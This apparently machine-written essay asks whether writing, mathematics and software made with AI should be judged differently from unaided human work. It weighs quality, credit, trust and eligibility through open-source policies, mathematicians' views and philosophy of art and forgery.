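# Should work made with AI be judged differently from unaided human work? Writing, mathematics and software

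## What is judged when a person and an AI make something together

AI-assisted work is writing, mathematics, software, music or film in which a person made substantial choices or parts and an AI system made others. In AI-generated work, an AI system produced the content and a person supplied little beyond the request. Both spread quickly after late 2022, when ChatGPT brought large language models (programs that produce text or code in response to written requests) to the general public. Publishers, mathematicians, prize juries and the people who run open-source software projects have had to decide how to treat such work, and they have reached different decisions.

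People usually ask whether work made with AI should meet the same standard as unaided human work. "Standard" covers at least four things, and the answer may differ for each.

### Four judgements

Quality is how good the work is, for example whether an essay persuades, a proof is correct and explains something, or a program currently does what it should. Credit is recognition for making something, such as a byline, a prize or a promotion. Trust is how far a reader or user can rely on the work without checking it themselves. Eligibility is whether anyone may submit the work to a journal, prize or project.

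A person can answer "the same" to one of these questions and "differently" to another without contradiction. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, and his colleagues gave a simple case of a geometry problem to a system built on Google's Gemini model. The proof was "very elegant, correct, beautifully written", he told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, and they could follow it line by line. It met the standards of quality and trust he would apply to a colleague's proof. But it also showed the team how to approach the general case, and he didn't know whom to credit for that. "Who is that idea due to?" he asked. He believed he would have found the proof himself given enough time, then said he wasn't sure.

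A hiring committee might distinguish more sharply between the work and the person who submits it. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), an essay on the future of mathematics departments, imagines a candidate who has pushed some buttons and produced a stack of papers solving long-standing problems, without deeply understanding any of them. According to the essay, the committee would have no reason to make an offer, even if every theorem were true. Writers make a similar distinction about their own work. According to *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI help can keep the quality of professional writing steady while the writers feel less that the text is theirs.

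A work's eligibility can be decided without judging anything else about it. *Hostages* (2026) reports that some mathematics journals have temporarily stopped taking submissions because AI has driven up the number of papers. While closed, a journal turns away all papers without judging them, including good papers and papers written without AI.

### From correcting grammar to a single request

The answers also depend on how much the AI did, and several groups have drawn up scales for that. STM, a trade body of scholarly publishers, lists nine kinds of use by task in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). They range from tidying the language, through drafting text, to presenting AI output as if it were original data. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) sorts research in mathematics and machine learning into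 five levels by how much the AI does before a person steps in, from no AI to an agent that works through a research plan for hours or days. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) grades software work by who carries out a task, who splits it up and who starts it.

The choices the person made matter most in judging a finished piece, and five steps are enough to identify them. The table below applies these steps to three small jobs: an essay against closing a town library, a fix for a calendar program that leaves off the last day of each month, and a lemma, which is a minor result used in a larger proof. The lemma is that any finite network with at least as many links as points contains a closed loop. Its short proof has two cases. If some point has at most one link, removing that point leaves a smaller network that still has at least as many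 links as points. If every point has at least two links, anyone who walks along them without doubling back must eventually return to a point already visited.

| Step | Essay | Lemma and proof | Bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language correction | The person writes the essay; the AI fixes grammar and clumsy wording. | The person finds and writes the proof; the AI corrects the English. | The programmer writes the fix; the AI tidies the comments. |
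| Suggestions | The AI proposes objections to answer; the person picks some and writes the replies. | The AI suggests removing a point with at most one link; the person works out the rest. | The AI guesses that a loop stops a day early; the programmer confirms it and corrects the line. |
| Drafting under direction | The person supplies the thesis, the evidence and the order; the AI writes paragraphs; the person revises them. | The person lays out the two cases; the AI writes the argument for each; the person checks it. | The programmer finds the fault and tells the AI what to change and what to test, then reads the result. |
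| Generation with selection | The AI writes six essays; the person submits the best. | The AI produces several proofs; the person picks one that holds up. | The AI produces three fixes that work; the programmer picks the simplest. |
| Generation from one request | The person asks for an essay against the closure and submits what comes back. | The person pastes in the statement and submits the proof. | The person pastes in the bug report and submits the code. |

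Work is plainly AI-assisted when the AI does no more than draft under a person's direction, and plainly AI-generated when it comes from a single request. It is harder to classify when the AI generates material and a person selects from it, since choosing can be next to nothing or most of the labour. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT on an open question about an optimisation method from 1983. Quanta Magazine reported that the model kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt, kept what was right and fed it back, and after about twelve hours over three days he had a proof of a simplified version. Someone without his training could have typed the same first request, but would probably have ended up with a wrong proof.

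Where a work falls on this range doesn't determine how good it is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about its own six levels of autonomy, which "do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit". Readers also can't tell from the finished work how much the AI did. The proof about loops is so short that the same text could come from a person who used AI only to check the grammar or from one who gave it the statement and left it to write the whole proof.

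### How editors, referees and maintainers judge

Writing, mathematics and software each have people whose job is to judge work, and until recently they seldom had to ask which parts a machine had made.

A book or magazine editor reads a manuscript, decides whether to take it, and works with the writer on structure and sentences. Readers and critics judge the work later. An editor has to read an essay to judge whether it is good, because no test can replace reading it.

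Before accepting a paper, a mathematics journal sends it to referees, experts who check it, usually without pay. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) reports that papers in some fields routinely run past a hundred pages, and that only the most prominent results can count on a careful line-by-line check. For the rest, referees rely on what Klowden and Tao call "smell", an experienced reader's impression of whether an argument is sound before any detailed checking. This has worked tolerably well, because mathematicians with good intuition tend to make repairable errors, while the work of those without it tends to show obvious signs of trouble.

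In an open-source project, anyone may read the code and propose a change, called a pull request. Automatic tests run the program on cases that somebody thought to write down. A maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project and looks after them later, then reads the changed lines and accepts them, rejects them or asks for revisions. This is called code review. The maintainer's reading matters because the calendar fix might pass every test and still go wrong in a leap year if nobody had written a test for 29 February. The maintainer's guess about whether the contributor will still be around to repair it also matters.

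Expert attention is scarce in all three fields, so editors, referees and maintainers have used how the work looks and whose name is on it to decide how much attention to give it.

### What a byline signalled

A name on a piece of work traditionally signalled that the person had put in the effort, had the skill, knew the subject, and would take responsibility if the work turned out to be wrong. Koberda (2026) writes in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that when a doctoral thesis had strong, original results, a reader could reasonably conclude that the student was technically able, persistent, familiar with the field and, to some meaningful degree, independent. Solving an open problem served a similar purpose later in a career. According to *Math after AI* (2026), it is the easiest way to verify that somebody has done something both new and interesting.

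An author's name has never been a perfect signal of who wrote a work. J.R. Moehringer wrote the tennis player Andre Agassi's memoir *Open*, which has Agassi's name on the cover, but *assisted authorship* points out that no one calls Agassi a fraud. Readers can take his name as assurance about the life described, if not about who wrote the sentences. Mathematicians have a stricter custom. They list authors alphabetically rather than by who proved the most, and according to *Mathematicians need to act* they take full ownership of what they write.

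AI weakens these inferences because a person can now get the product without the effort, skill or knowledge it used to require. Klowden and Tao call this a "decoupling" of the outward form of a work from the thinking behind it. Solving problems, training students and building theories used to advance together, so mathematicians could measure one and assume the others. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) expects them to stop advancing together once AI tools pursue the measured one hard enough. Some bylines no longer name a person. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem, a question about points in a plane that one of its models settled in May 2026, lists only the company.

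Koberda adds that people who never use AI lose the signal too, because the reader of a finished theorem generally cannot tell whether its author used AI. Hiring offers some evidence for this. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term remote jobs, gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter to fit the job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications from before and after the launch. Before it, applicants whose letters closely matched the job were more likely to hear back from the employer. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%, and it fell for letters written without the tool as well as for letters written with it. Employers relied more on the platform's reputation scores, which reflect past jobs, and this may well favour established workers over newcomers. GPT-4 had come out a month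 before the button, so the button may not explain the whole drop, and cover letters are very different from theorems. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if Koberda is right.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before a journal has accepted them), with data up to June 2024. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers that showed no sign of AI help, but with a worse chance in papers that did. The study inferred AI use from abstracts alone, which is a rough method, and the models of the time were much weaker than today's, so the size of the effect has probably changed. Still, it is hard to see why complex prose would have become a good sign of quality again. This could affect how younger mathematicians are judged, and one respondent in *Early career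 researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) asks how committees will know "that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers".

Using AI undermines responsibility less than the other things being judged, since a person can promise to answer for text they did not write. But the promise means little if they cannot find the mistakes. Tao reports that a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that several of the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to check the proofs.

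### What AI can do in late 2026

In mathematics, AI can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help, according to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026). *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He published the result with a 17-million-line formal proof, written in a computer language that lets a program check every step. In software, coding agents read a project's files, change them, run the result and correct their own errors. The longest unattended session that Zimmer and colleagues describe lasted more than 20 hours, and Physics Today (2026) reported that by June AI tools could write code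 faster than any human could debug it. AI's writing is harder to evaluate. Kusumegi and colleagues observe that models in 2024 could already produce polished professional text on any scientific topic almost without effort. In August 2026, Tao wrote that the grammar of AI's mathematical prose is nearly flawless, but that the text very often dwells on trivial points and rushes past the most interesting part of the argument.

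### Five views

Much of the disagreement about AI-assisted work concerns which of the four judgements should depend on how the work was made. Five views on this come up repeatedly.

- Only the finished work should count: András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal is to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether humans, AI or both make the discoveries.
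- How a work came about is part of its worth, so that two identical poems may deserve different esteem if one came out of a year of somebody's life and the other out of a single request.
- A named human must answer for the work, whatever tools helped to produce it.
- Credit should follow the contribution, including the AI's, and some mathematicians, as *Quick clarification on authorship* records, would under certain circumstances name as author an AI system that has generated a valid proof.
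- Reviewers may refuse or limit AI-made submissions, even good ones, because the hours for checking them come from a small number of people.

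## The view that only the finished work should be judged

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects, states this view plainly. Its *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* says that open source has thrived for decades because peers reviewed each contribution on its technical merits, and that code from AI tools "should be treated no differently".

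Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, took much the same position by vote in August 2026. The first of the eight proposals on the ballot would have banned contributions written with the help of language models, but Slashdot's *Debian Decides* reports that a more permissive text won. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) holds contributions to the same standards of quality, correctness, maintainability and legal compliance "regardless of how and with which tools they were produced". It encourages contributors to disclose AI use but doesn't require it. Marc Haber, who wrote the text, regretted the loss of contributors, which he thought either result would have caused, and suggested revisiting the question in about two years.

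Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, also calls AI "a tool, just like other tools we use", in a message that Willison (2026) reproduced in July. Another Linux developer, Ted Ts'o (2026), adds in *Quote of the week* that neural networks were helping to select bug fixes for older versions of Linux as early as 2018. If Debian banned all code that AI tools had ever helped to build, it would have to go back to the Linux it shipped in Debian 8. This is a good argument against a ban that broad, but it is weaker against a ban limited to code that AI wrote, because those networks selected fixes and didn't write them.

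The mathematician Najib Idrissi, of Université Paris Cité, asks language models for references, code, counterexamples and proofs. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) sees no good reason to let a machine prove "Lemma 3.2" but not "Theorem A". The same statement can be a lemma in one paper and the main theorem of another, so anyone who accepts machine help with lemmas has to explain why main theorems are different. One possible difference is that the main theorem brings the reward, but this affects credit rather than the quality of the proof.

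In his essay "Proofs and Prompts", András Juhász imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks using AI but decline because they care most about running the experiments themselves. He thinks mathematicians who want to keep AI away from certain problems are doing the same. Either the problems have no value to the public, in which case people may ask why anyone pays for the work, or keeping AI out delays a benefit to the public.

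The comparison with medicine is somewhat weak, because a drug cures a patient who has no idea how it works, while a theorem in pure mathematics may do very little for anyone until somebody understands it. Juhász partly answers this objection by pointing out that when a model produces a readable proof, people can study its techniques and generalise them.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

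1. Whether a proof is valid, a program correct or a sentence clear depends on what it contains. Two identical texts are equally valid, correct or clear, wherever they came from.
2. So origin can bear on quality only as evidence, in the way that a restaurant's reputation is evidence about tonight's dinner.
3. Someone who has examined the quality directly no longer needs that evidence.
4. Therefore, once a judge has examined a work, its origin should make no difference to how good the judge takes it to be.

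Suppose two programmers submit the same one-line fix for the calendar program's missing last day, one typed by hand and the other pasted from an AI tool. Either both fixes make the program show 31 March or neither does, so a maintainer would be wrong to accept one and reject the other as worse code. On this view, a reader would also be wrong to lower an essay's mark only because they learn that AI drafted it.

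The Linux Foundation's own guidance contains an exception to the first premise. Two identical files can have different legal status if one contributor copied from a project whose licence forbids it. The foundation therefore asks contributors to check that the AI tool's terms don't conflict with the project's licence, and that they have permission for any third-party code in the output. Defenders of the view can correctly reply that a programmer who pastes code from a website has to make the same check. But somebody still has to ask where the code came from, and they can't always tell by reading it.

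### Poems without poets

Literary critics debated whether to judge only the finished work long before computers could write passable poems. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, first published in 1946, the critic William Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley (1954) argue that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable as a standard" for judging whether a literary work succeeds. They reason that if the poet carried out the plan, the poem shows it, and if not, the critic has to look outside the poem for a plan that never took effect in it. They compare judging a poem to judging "a pudding or a machine", where the only requirement is that it work.

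One of Wimsatt and Beardsley's examples is T. S. Eliot's "Prufrock". Its speaker has heard mermaids singing, which the speaker of a John Donne poem wishes to do. Eliot was still alive when they wrote, so a critic could have asked him whether he had Donne in mind. They thought his answer would have had nothing to do with the poem.

They accept that a designing mind causes a poem, and they weren't considering poems without poets. But they deny that the cause supplies the standard for judging the poem, and the argument about AI needs only that denial. Beardsley later went further and argued that a text can mean something nobody meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics* recounts his example of a sentence with a printer's error for "indignation": "Jensen argued like a man filled with righteous indigestion". Opponents can answer that people count such accidents as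 texts only because they resemble texts that somebody did intend. That may be right, and it may also be true of a language model's essay, but it doesn't make the essay any less clear or persuasive.

Philosophers have mostly attacked Beardsley's claim that intention is irrelevant to what a work means. His claim that intention is irrelevant to how good a work is matters more here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have written little against it, though they don't necessarily accept it. Beardsley did, however, use intention to define a work of art, as something its maker intended to be capable of giving an experience with a marked aesthetic character. He also included things of a kind that people typically make with that intention, so an AI-generated sonnet might still qualify.

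Roland Barthes is more famous in this debate but gives this view less useful support. In *The Death of the Author* (1967), he takes a sentence about a woman's fears and whims from a Balzac story and asks who is speaking. He says nobody can ever know whether it is the story's hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the author with his literary ideas about femininity, or some universal wisdom. He argues that a text is a "tissue of quotations" that comes together only in the reader, so its unity "lies not in its origin but in its destination". Gunkel applies this to language models in *AI Signals The Death Of The Author*. He argues that readers give a model's text its meaning by interpreting it, as they have always done with *Hamlet*.

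These arguments are about meaning, and a text can mean a great deal and still be bad. Barthes wanted to get rid of the critic as well as the author, which leaves nobody to judge the work. *Texts Without Authors* objects that on his account no reading could be wrong, yet it is plainly wrong to read *Animal Farm* as an allegory of the 2016 American election. The paper argues that some AI-generated texts have definite meanings, which readers can find by imagining an ideal author behind the words. Literary scholars never gave up real authors either. Authors remain a constant point of reference in the field, according to *Why Literature Professors Turned Against Authors* in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

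### Second languages and disabilities

How polished a piece of writing is has always depended on the writer's fluency in the language and access to help, as well as on the quality of the thought. Andre Agassi had a professional write his memoir, and a rich laboratory can hire an editor. A mathematician in Hanoi with a good theorem and rough English can now get similar help from a language model for very little. If a journal marks the paper down because a language model smoothed the sentences, it penalizes the author for a disadvantage unrelated to the mathematics.

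The case is clearer for disabled programmers, some of whom can type only briefly before pain stops them. With a coding agent, they can describe a change, read the result, correct it, and perhaps work full-time again. A rule that code must be written by hand excludes them, however good their judgement is.

Rules based on how work was made can allow exceptions, but people have to ask for them and some who need them may be refused. One of the losing Debian proposals would have required people to write their bug reports, mailing-list messages and blog posts without any help from a language model, though moderators could have made "narrow and tailored exceptions". A contributor with dyslexia might have got one after explaining the condition to a team of strangers, but someone who wrote English slowly and awkwardly might not have. If the project judged messages only on clarity and accuracy, nobody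 would need an exception.

Gunkel adds that, historically, the author as a figure of authority "was usually a white guy". Readers who go by the name on the cover can let that history influence how they judge the work.

The fairness argument is strongest for language correction and for drafting under direction, where the tool compensates for limited English or limited use of the hands. It is weaker when someone submits the unedited output of a single request, because the tool has then supplied the ideas too, and neither limitation explains the need for that. A journal could try to permit the first kind of help and forbid the second, but it would have trouble telling them apart. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, warns that nobody can reliably infer hidden AI use from prose style, and would instead apply the same baseline to every paper.

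### When nobody can examine the whole work

The third premise assumes that the judge has examined the work's quality directly. Patterson (1990) remarks in *Intention* that Wimsatt and Beardsley wanted critics to have a monopoly on evaluation, at a time when the study of English literature was becoming an academic profession. A professional critic can spend weeks on one poem, but a magazine editor with hundreds of submissions doesn't have that time, and nobody checks most mathematics papers line by line.

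A calculation with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose 90 out of 100 proofs by trusted colleagues are right, and 60 out of 100 by a machine. If referees catch every error, every accepted proof is right, and knowing its origin adds nothing. If they catch four errors in five, they accept two wrong proofs along with the colleagues' 90 right ones, and eight along with the machine's 60. About 2% of the colleagues' accepted proofs are then wrong, against about 12% of the machine's, even though the referees treated everyone alike. The difference grows if machine errors are harder to spot, and Idrissi thinks that polish can hide a gap in a proof. If referees caught only half of the machine's errors, a quarter of its accepted proofs would be wrong.

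So when a work has been only partly checked, its origin is still evidence of its quality. The strength of that evidence depends on actual error rates, which will differ between systems and change as they improve.

Idrissi accepts this. For now he is more suspicious of an AI argument than of one from a colleague whose work he knows. He asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat the models' agreement as confirmation, because their errors aren't independent. He calls his suspicion empirical and would revise it if reliable evidence showed that particular systems made fewer mistakes than people. Even then he would keep auditing, since a system can perform differently after an update or on a new subject. This seems the right reply, because an argument's origin affects how hard he looks for mistakes but not what counts as one.

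Torvalds (2026) makes a more practical argument. Another Linux developer had objected that calling language models "just another tool" amounted to saying that Linux was immune to AI slop, meaning careless machine-made submissions. Torvalds replied in January 2026 that the people who send slop won't label it. A rule about AI code therefore affects only honest contributors, and a maintainer who checked unlabelled code less carefully would be giving the worst submissions the least scrutiny. He is surely right about labels, but maintainers still have to read whatever arrives. According to the series note to Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026), AI makes papers easy to produce, but refereeing them still takes a lot of work. The same is true of code.

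Debian shifts some of the work of checking AI output from reviewers to contributors, who must understand, review and test it before they submit it. Contributors must also seek agreement before making changes that affect many packages. This second rule applies whether or not AI is involved, so it limits reviewers' workload without treating AI code as a special case, but only if contributors follow it.

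A program that checks formal proofs gives the same result no matter who wrote the proof, so it comes closest to the kind of judge the argument assumes. Idrissi notes that even then, a person has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the mathematics being claimed.

A correct proof can still be a poor one. David Bachman, a mathematics professor, imagines a verified proof ten billion lines long that no human could read in a lifetime. In *The Leiden Declaration*, he asks whether mathematicians should reject such a proof, and what role it should play if they don't. Idrissi says that if AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be very interested, but he wouldn't consider the work "done" until he understood why the answer was true. Someone who judges only finished work can agree with him, because a good proof should help readers understand why its result is true.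 A human proof that grinds through thousands of cases also fails to do this.

### What the argument leaves out

Sophie Huiberts, who writes about mathematical optimisation, thinks that good finished work isn't enough. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, she describes readable papers with proper citations by colleagues who had a model solve problems within their expertise. A year earlier she would have called them "nice" or even "good". She now thinks many of them fail a duty specific to AI-assisted work, because their authors did less work, and work of a different kind, and say little about how they did it. She wants a full methods section, about a page long. Someone who would judge only the finished work can answer that leaving out that section doesn't make the theorem any less true. If readers do need to know the method, a journal can require it as part of the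 paper, but the journal is then asking how the work was done.

A larger gap in the argument concerns credit. Its premises are about what a text contains, and readers can't tell from two identical texts what each author did. Guo judges correctness by the same standard with or without AI, but when he assesses a paper as a human contribution, he subtracts everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually". What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. Guo doesn't need to find out who used AI, since he makes the same deduction for everybody. This is consistent but harsh, because a student who spends a month proving a lemma by hand gets no credit for it if a chatbot could have proved it quickly.

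Juhász replies that people can go on valuing a human proof as a human achievement, as they value handcrafted goods, without keeping AI out. That seems fair, since someone who pays extra for a hand-thrown bowl needn't believe that it works better than a factory-made one. But Juhász thereby concedes that origin matters to something people care about.

Bachman is willing to give up more. He suggests that proven mathematics belongs to humanity as a whole, and that lost credit for individuals "may just be the price to pay" for faster progress. He acknowledges that a mathematician can spend years on one theorem for a single line on a CV, and that invitations, grants and tenure all depend on getting credit for it. He wants the profession to develop new forms of recognition.

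Idrissi points out that a flood of correct results leaves people with an enormous amount of sorting, connecting and explaining to do, and that they need time and recognition to do it. Most of the people able to do that work are mathematicians who built their careers on getting credit for theorems. Mathematics will need them if finished work is to be judged on its merits.

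## The view that how a work was made is part of its worth

Juhász allows that people may value a proof as a human achievement. In doing so, he concedes the main point of the opposing view, that a work's history can be part of what makes it valuable. Defenders of that view hold it for three different reasons: a work can be an achievement, it can be one person addressing another, and it can leave people understanding something they didn't understand before. These reasons count against different uses of AI, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

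Two cases help to distinguish them. A novelist has an AI system draft a whole novel and then rewrites every line. A mathematician gets a complete proof from an AI system and studies it until she can explain each step, answer questions about it and use its ideas elsewhere.

### Achievement

In 1937 a museum in Rotterdam unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, which the critic Abraham Bredius called "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". It was actually by Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whose own work critics had dismissed. One of his forgeries ended up in Hermann Göring's collection, and he confessed only after the Second World War, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy.

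The philosopher Alfred Lessing (1965) argued in *What is wrong with a forgery?* that a forgery needn't be aesthetically worse than an original, because the canvas looked the same after the forger's confession as before. The writer Arthur Koestler thought that anyone who preferred a poor original to an excellent forgery was confused or a snob.

The philosopher Denis Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes*, answers them with a story about a piano recording. Smith hears a new recording of some very difficult Liszt studies and marvels at the pianist's speed and control. Jones then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped it up. Smith loses his enthusiasm, though the sounds haven't changed. Dutton thinks Smith has good reason to be disappointed, because he thought he was hearing what ten fingers can do.

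According to Dutton, every work of art results from a performance, even a painting made with nobody watching. To judge a performance, people need some idea of what the performer did and within what limits. Someone listening to Schubert's setting of Goethe's poem "Erlkönig" hears pleasant sounds, but also how Schubert dealt with a text with three voices. On this view, a forgery is an artistic crime because it misrepresents the achievement. Van Meegeren imitated seventeenth-century Dutch painting well enough to fool experts, which was an achievement, but of a different kind from Vermeer's.

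Dutton borrows a test from the philosopher John Dewey. If people admire an object as a primitive carving and then learn that it is a natural accident, they can still call it jagged, and perhaps even graceful, but not witty or economical. An AI-generated sonnet is an awkward case for this test because the model learned from text that took plenty of human wit to write, but nobody was being witty in the sonnet itself.

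Lessing's side can reasonably answer that the recording sounds as good to Smith as ever and that the pianist deserves less praise, which separates the quality of the music from the credit for it. Dutton would reply that informed listeners never hear mere sounds, so the two can't be separated so neatly. Part of this dispute is about how broadly to use the word "aesthetic". Both sides can agree that Smith admired a feat of playing that never took place, and the achievement argument depends on little more than that.

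Dutton's argument therefore counts against misrepresentation more than against the use of machines. He wouldn't oppose speeding up recordings electronically if it became accepted practice. He expected that listeners would then praise the record company's "tempo-engineering" and that engineers would get credit on the album. He also describes a musician who misrepresents what he did, even though he made all of the music himself, by announcing an improvisation and playing a piece he composed beforehand.

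Correcting the language therefore doesn't change the achievement, unless readers admire the work for its prose. When an AI system drafts under direction, the person can still claim credit for an essay's argument but not for its sentences. Someone who generates six essays and picks the best has shown some judgement, perhaps a great deal. A single request usually leaves very little to admire. But Philosophy of the Arts (2008), a blog post that denies that a machine's output is an achievement, also quotes the conceptual artist Sol LeWitt, for whom the idea was the most important part of a work and carrying it out "a perfunctory affair". On LeWitt's terms, a single request could be an achievement if the idea in it were good enough, though the idea in "Write an essay against closing the library" is not.

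The novelist's sentences are her own achievement, but her plot may not be, because she can rewrite every line and still keep the characters and order of events that the AI system invented. If she lets readers praise her for the plot, she is doing what the engineers did to Smith. The mathematician has also done something hard, but she didn't discover the proof, and she would mislead people if she let them think she had.

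Undeclared AI work may also do harm beyond the deception itself. Irvin (2007) argues in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* that undetected forgeries distort people's understanding of art more widely by misrepresenting how works are historically related. Van Meegeren's later fakes contained more and more of his own mannerisms, and Dutton notes that his earlier fakes helped make the later ones look authentic. Undeclared AI novels could similarly change what critics expect from a talented beginner.

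One objection is that many admired works never had a single maker. A film has hundreds, and a singer's best phrases on a studio album may come from a dozen takes. Dutton himself accepts a recording of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* made in separate sessions, in which the voices stay powerful through the whole opera in a way no live cast could sustain, but he thinks listeners ought to know they are hearing such a recording. Film credits similarly tell the audience who held the camera and who wrote the script. Ghostwritten memoirs are harder to defend because the cover may name only the celebrity, although many readers assume that celebrities have help. These examples show that people can share an achievement. But a person did each part, so the examples don't show who, if anyone, achieved the part that an AI system made.

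Admiring difficulty at all might also be a bias. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that technology has made many once-valuable skills obsolete. Finding a ship's longitude once attracted enormous intellectual effort and large rewards. Satellites now let people with no expertise do it, and nobody regrets the change. If celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, Nguyen would count that as a discovery about the problems.

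This is convincing where people want the result for its use. Sailors wanted to know where they were, and users of a calendar program want to see the last day of the month. Mathematicians don't value difficulty for its own sake either, since they usually prefer a short, simple proof to a long, hard one. But a problem that is easy for a machine may still be very hard for a person, just as a forklift doesn't make weightlifting easy. Kendall Walton, another philosopher, commented on a draft of Dutton's essay that if God is as powerful as he is supposed to be, the Grand Canyon is hardly an achievement. Dutton took this to show that admiration for great art depends partly on a sense of human limitations. On that account, people who admire Schubert are admiring what someone with ordinary human limits managed to do, and they aren't mistaken about its difficulty.

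### Communication

A clumsy letter of condolence is not an achievement, but it can still matter a great deal because a particular person sat down and thought about the dead man and his widow. If the sender had instead typed one line into a chatbot and posted the result unread, nobody would have said those words to the widow, even if the text were the same.

This argument differs from Dutton's, because a forger could write a moving letter of condolence that was an impressive piece of work and still failed as a letter. A memoir reports the author's memories, so it also has to be true. If an AI system made up the afternoon when the author's father taught her to swim, the sentence about it is false, however well it reads.

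The argument doesn't require people to write their own words, though, because people can mean words that somebody else wrote. Couples say wedding vows that are centuries old, and people buy printed cards that say what they want to say. Ghostwritten memoirs are similar, since Agassi could read his ghostwriter's sentences, correct them and stand behind them. So a person can still communicate through a text that includes language corrections and suggestions, or through one drafted under their direction if they read the draft and mean it. Even a text produced from a single request can communicate what the sender means if they read it and find that it says exactly what they wanted to say, but a text that nobody has adopted can't count as communication.

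The novelist passes this test easily. Because she rewrote every line, she had to decide whether she meant each one, which some writers who work unaided don't do. The plot came from elsewhere, which doesn't matter for this test but mattered a good deal in judging her achievement.

Wimsatt and Beardsley would object that a poem's meaning doesn't depend on what anyone intended, and readers can be moved by a poem that nobody meant. But readers may also want to know what somebody else has felt or seen, and they can't learn that from a poem without a poet. Having a person behind the work seems to matter most for memoirs, letters and love poems, somewhat less for novels, and hardly at all for a manual or a bug fix. An essay against closing the library is in between. Its argument about bus routes is as strong as the facts behind it, but the sentence "I learned to read in that building" is worth nothing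 unless someone did learn to read there.

Panidapu, a student, writes in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that preferring human writing and art to AI-generated work isn't controversial, but that a random person shown one theorem by a mathematician and another by a language model might well not care which was which. Some mathematicians care very much. *Math after AI* reports that one of them, Weinreich, wants departments to reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI and to value AI-free papers more highly in promotion. The essay connects this position with a view of mathematics as an art of human expression, and replies that anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics would lose too much by turning down discoveries made with AI.

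Akshay Venkatesh, of the Institute for Advanced Study, describes his own research as something close to storytelling for his colleagues, with proofs as part of the grammar. When the hosts of Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) asked him whether it mattered if a proof came from a machine, he said he didn't see why a machine couldn't produce something he found interesting. So even if mathematics is a kind of storytelling, the author apparently doesn't have to be human, as long as people can follow the story.

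### Understanding

In the 1990s William Thurston, who had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that "what we are producing is human understanding." He rejected the idea that what mathematicians accomplish is proving theorems. People who are new to computers, he wrote, sometimes print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they didn't really want them. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a massive computer calculation to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. Thurston thought that the controversy over their proof had little to do with doubts about it, and more to do with people's desire to understand why the theorem was true.

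As a young man, Thurston quickly proved a series of dramatic results about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than others could understand them. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to stay out of it. Thurston blamed his own papers, which were hard for outsiders to read, and his belief that people mainly wanted answers, rather than any exhaustion of the subject. People also wanted to understand things for themselves and to have theorems of their own to prove. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

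Thurston did this damage without AI, through speed and poor explanation. An AI system could do the same to many fields at once. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners express a similar worry in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a statement they published on 11 September. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the statement came out a week after AI had settled one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until they could put them in a textbook. The medallists fear that a faster and faster supply of true-or-false answers could destroy this process.

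They object specifically to companies that use famous problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions without a proper account of the methods or of earlier work. They accept that AI could enhance real mathematical study, and nothing in the statement implies that a well-explained proof is worth less because an AI system found it.

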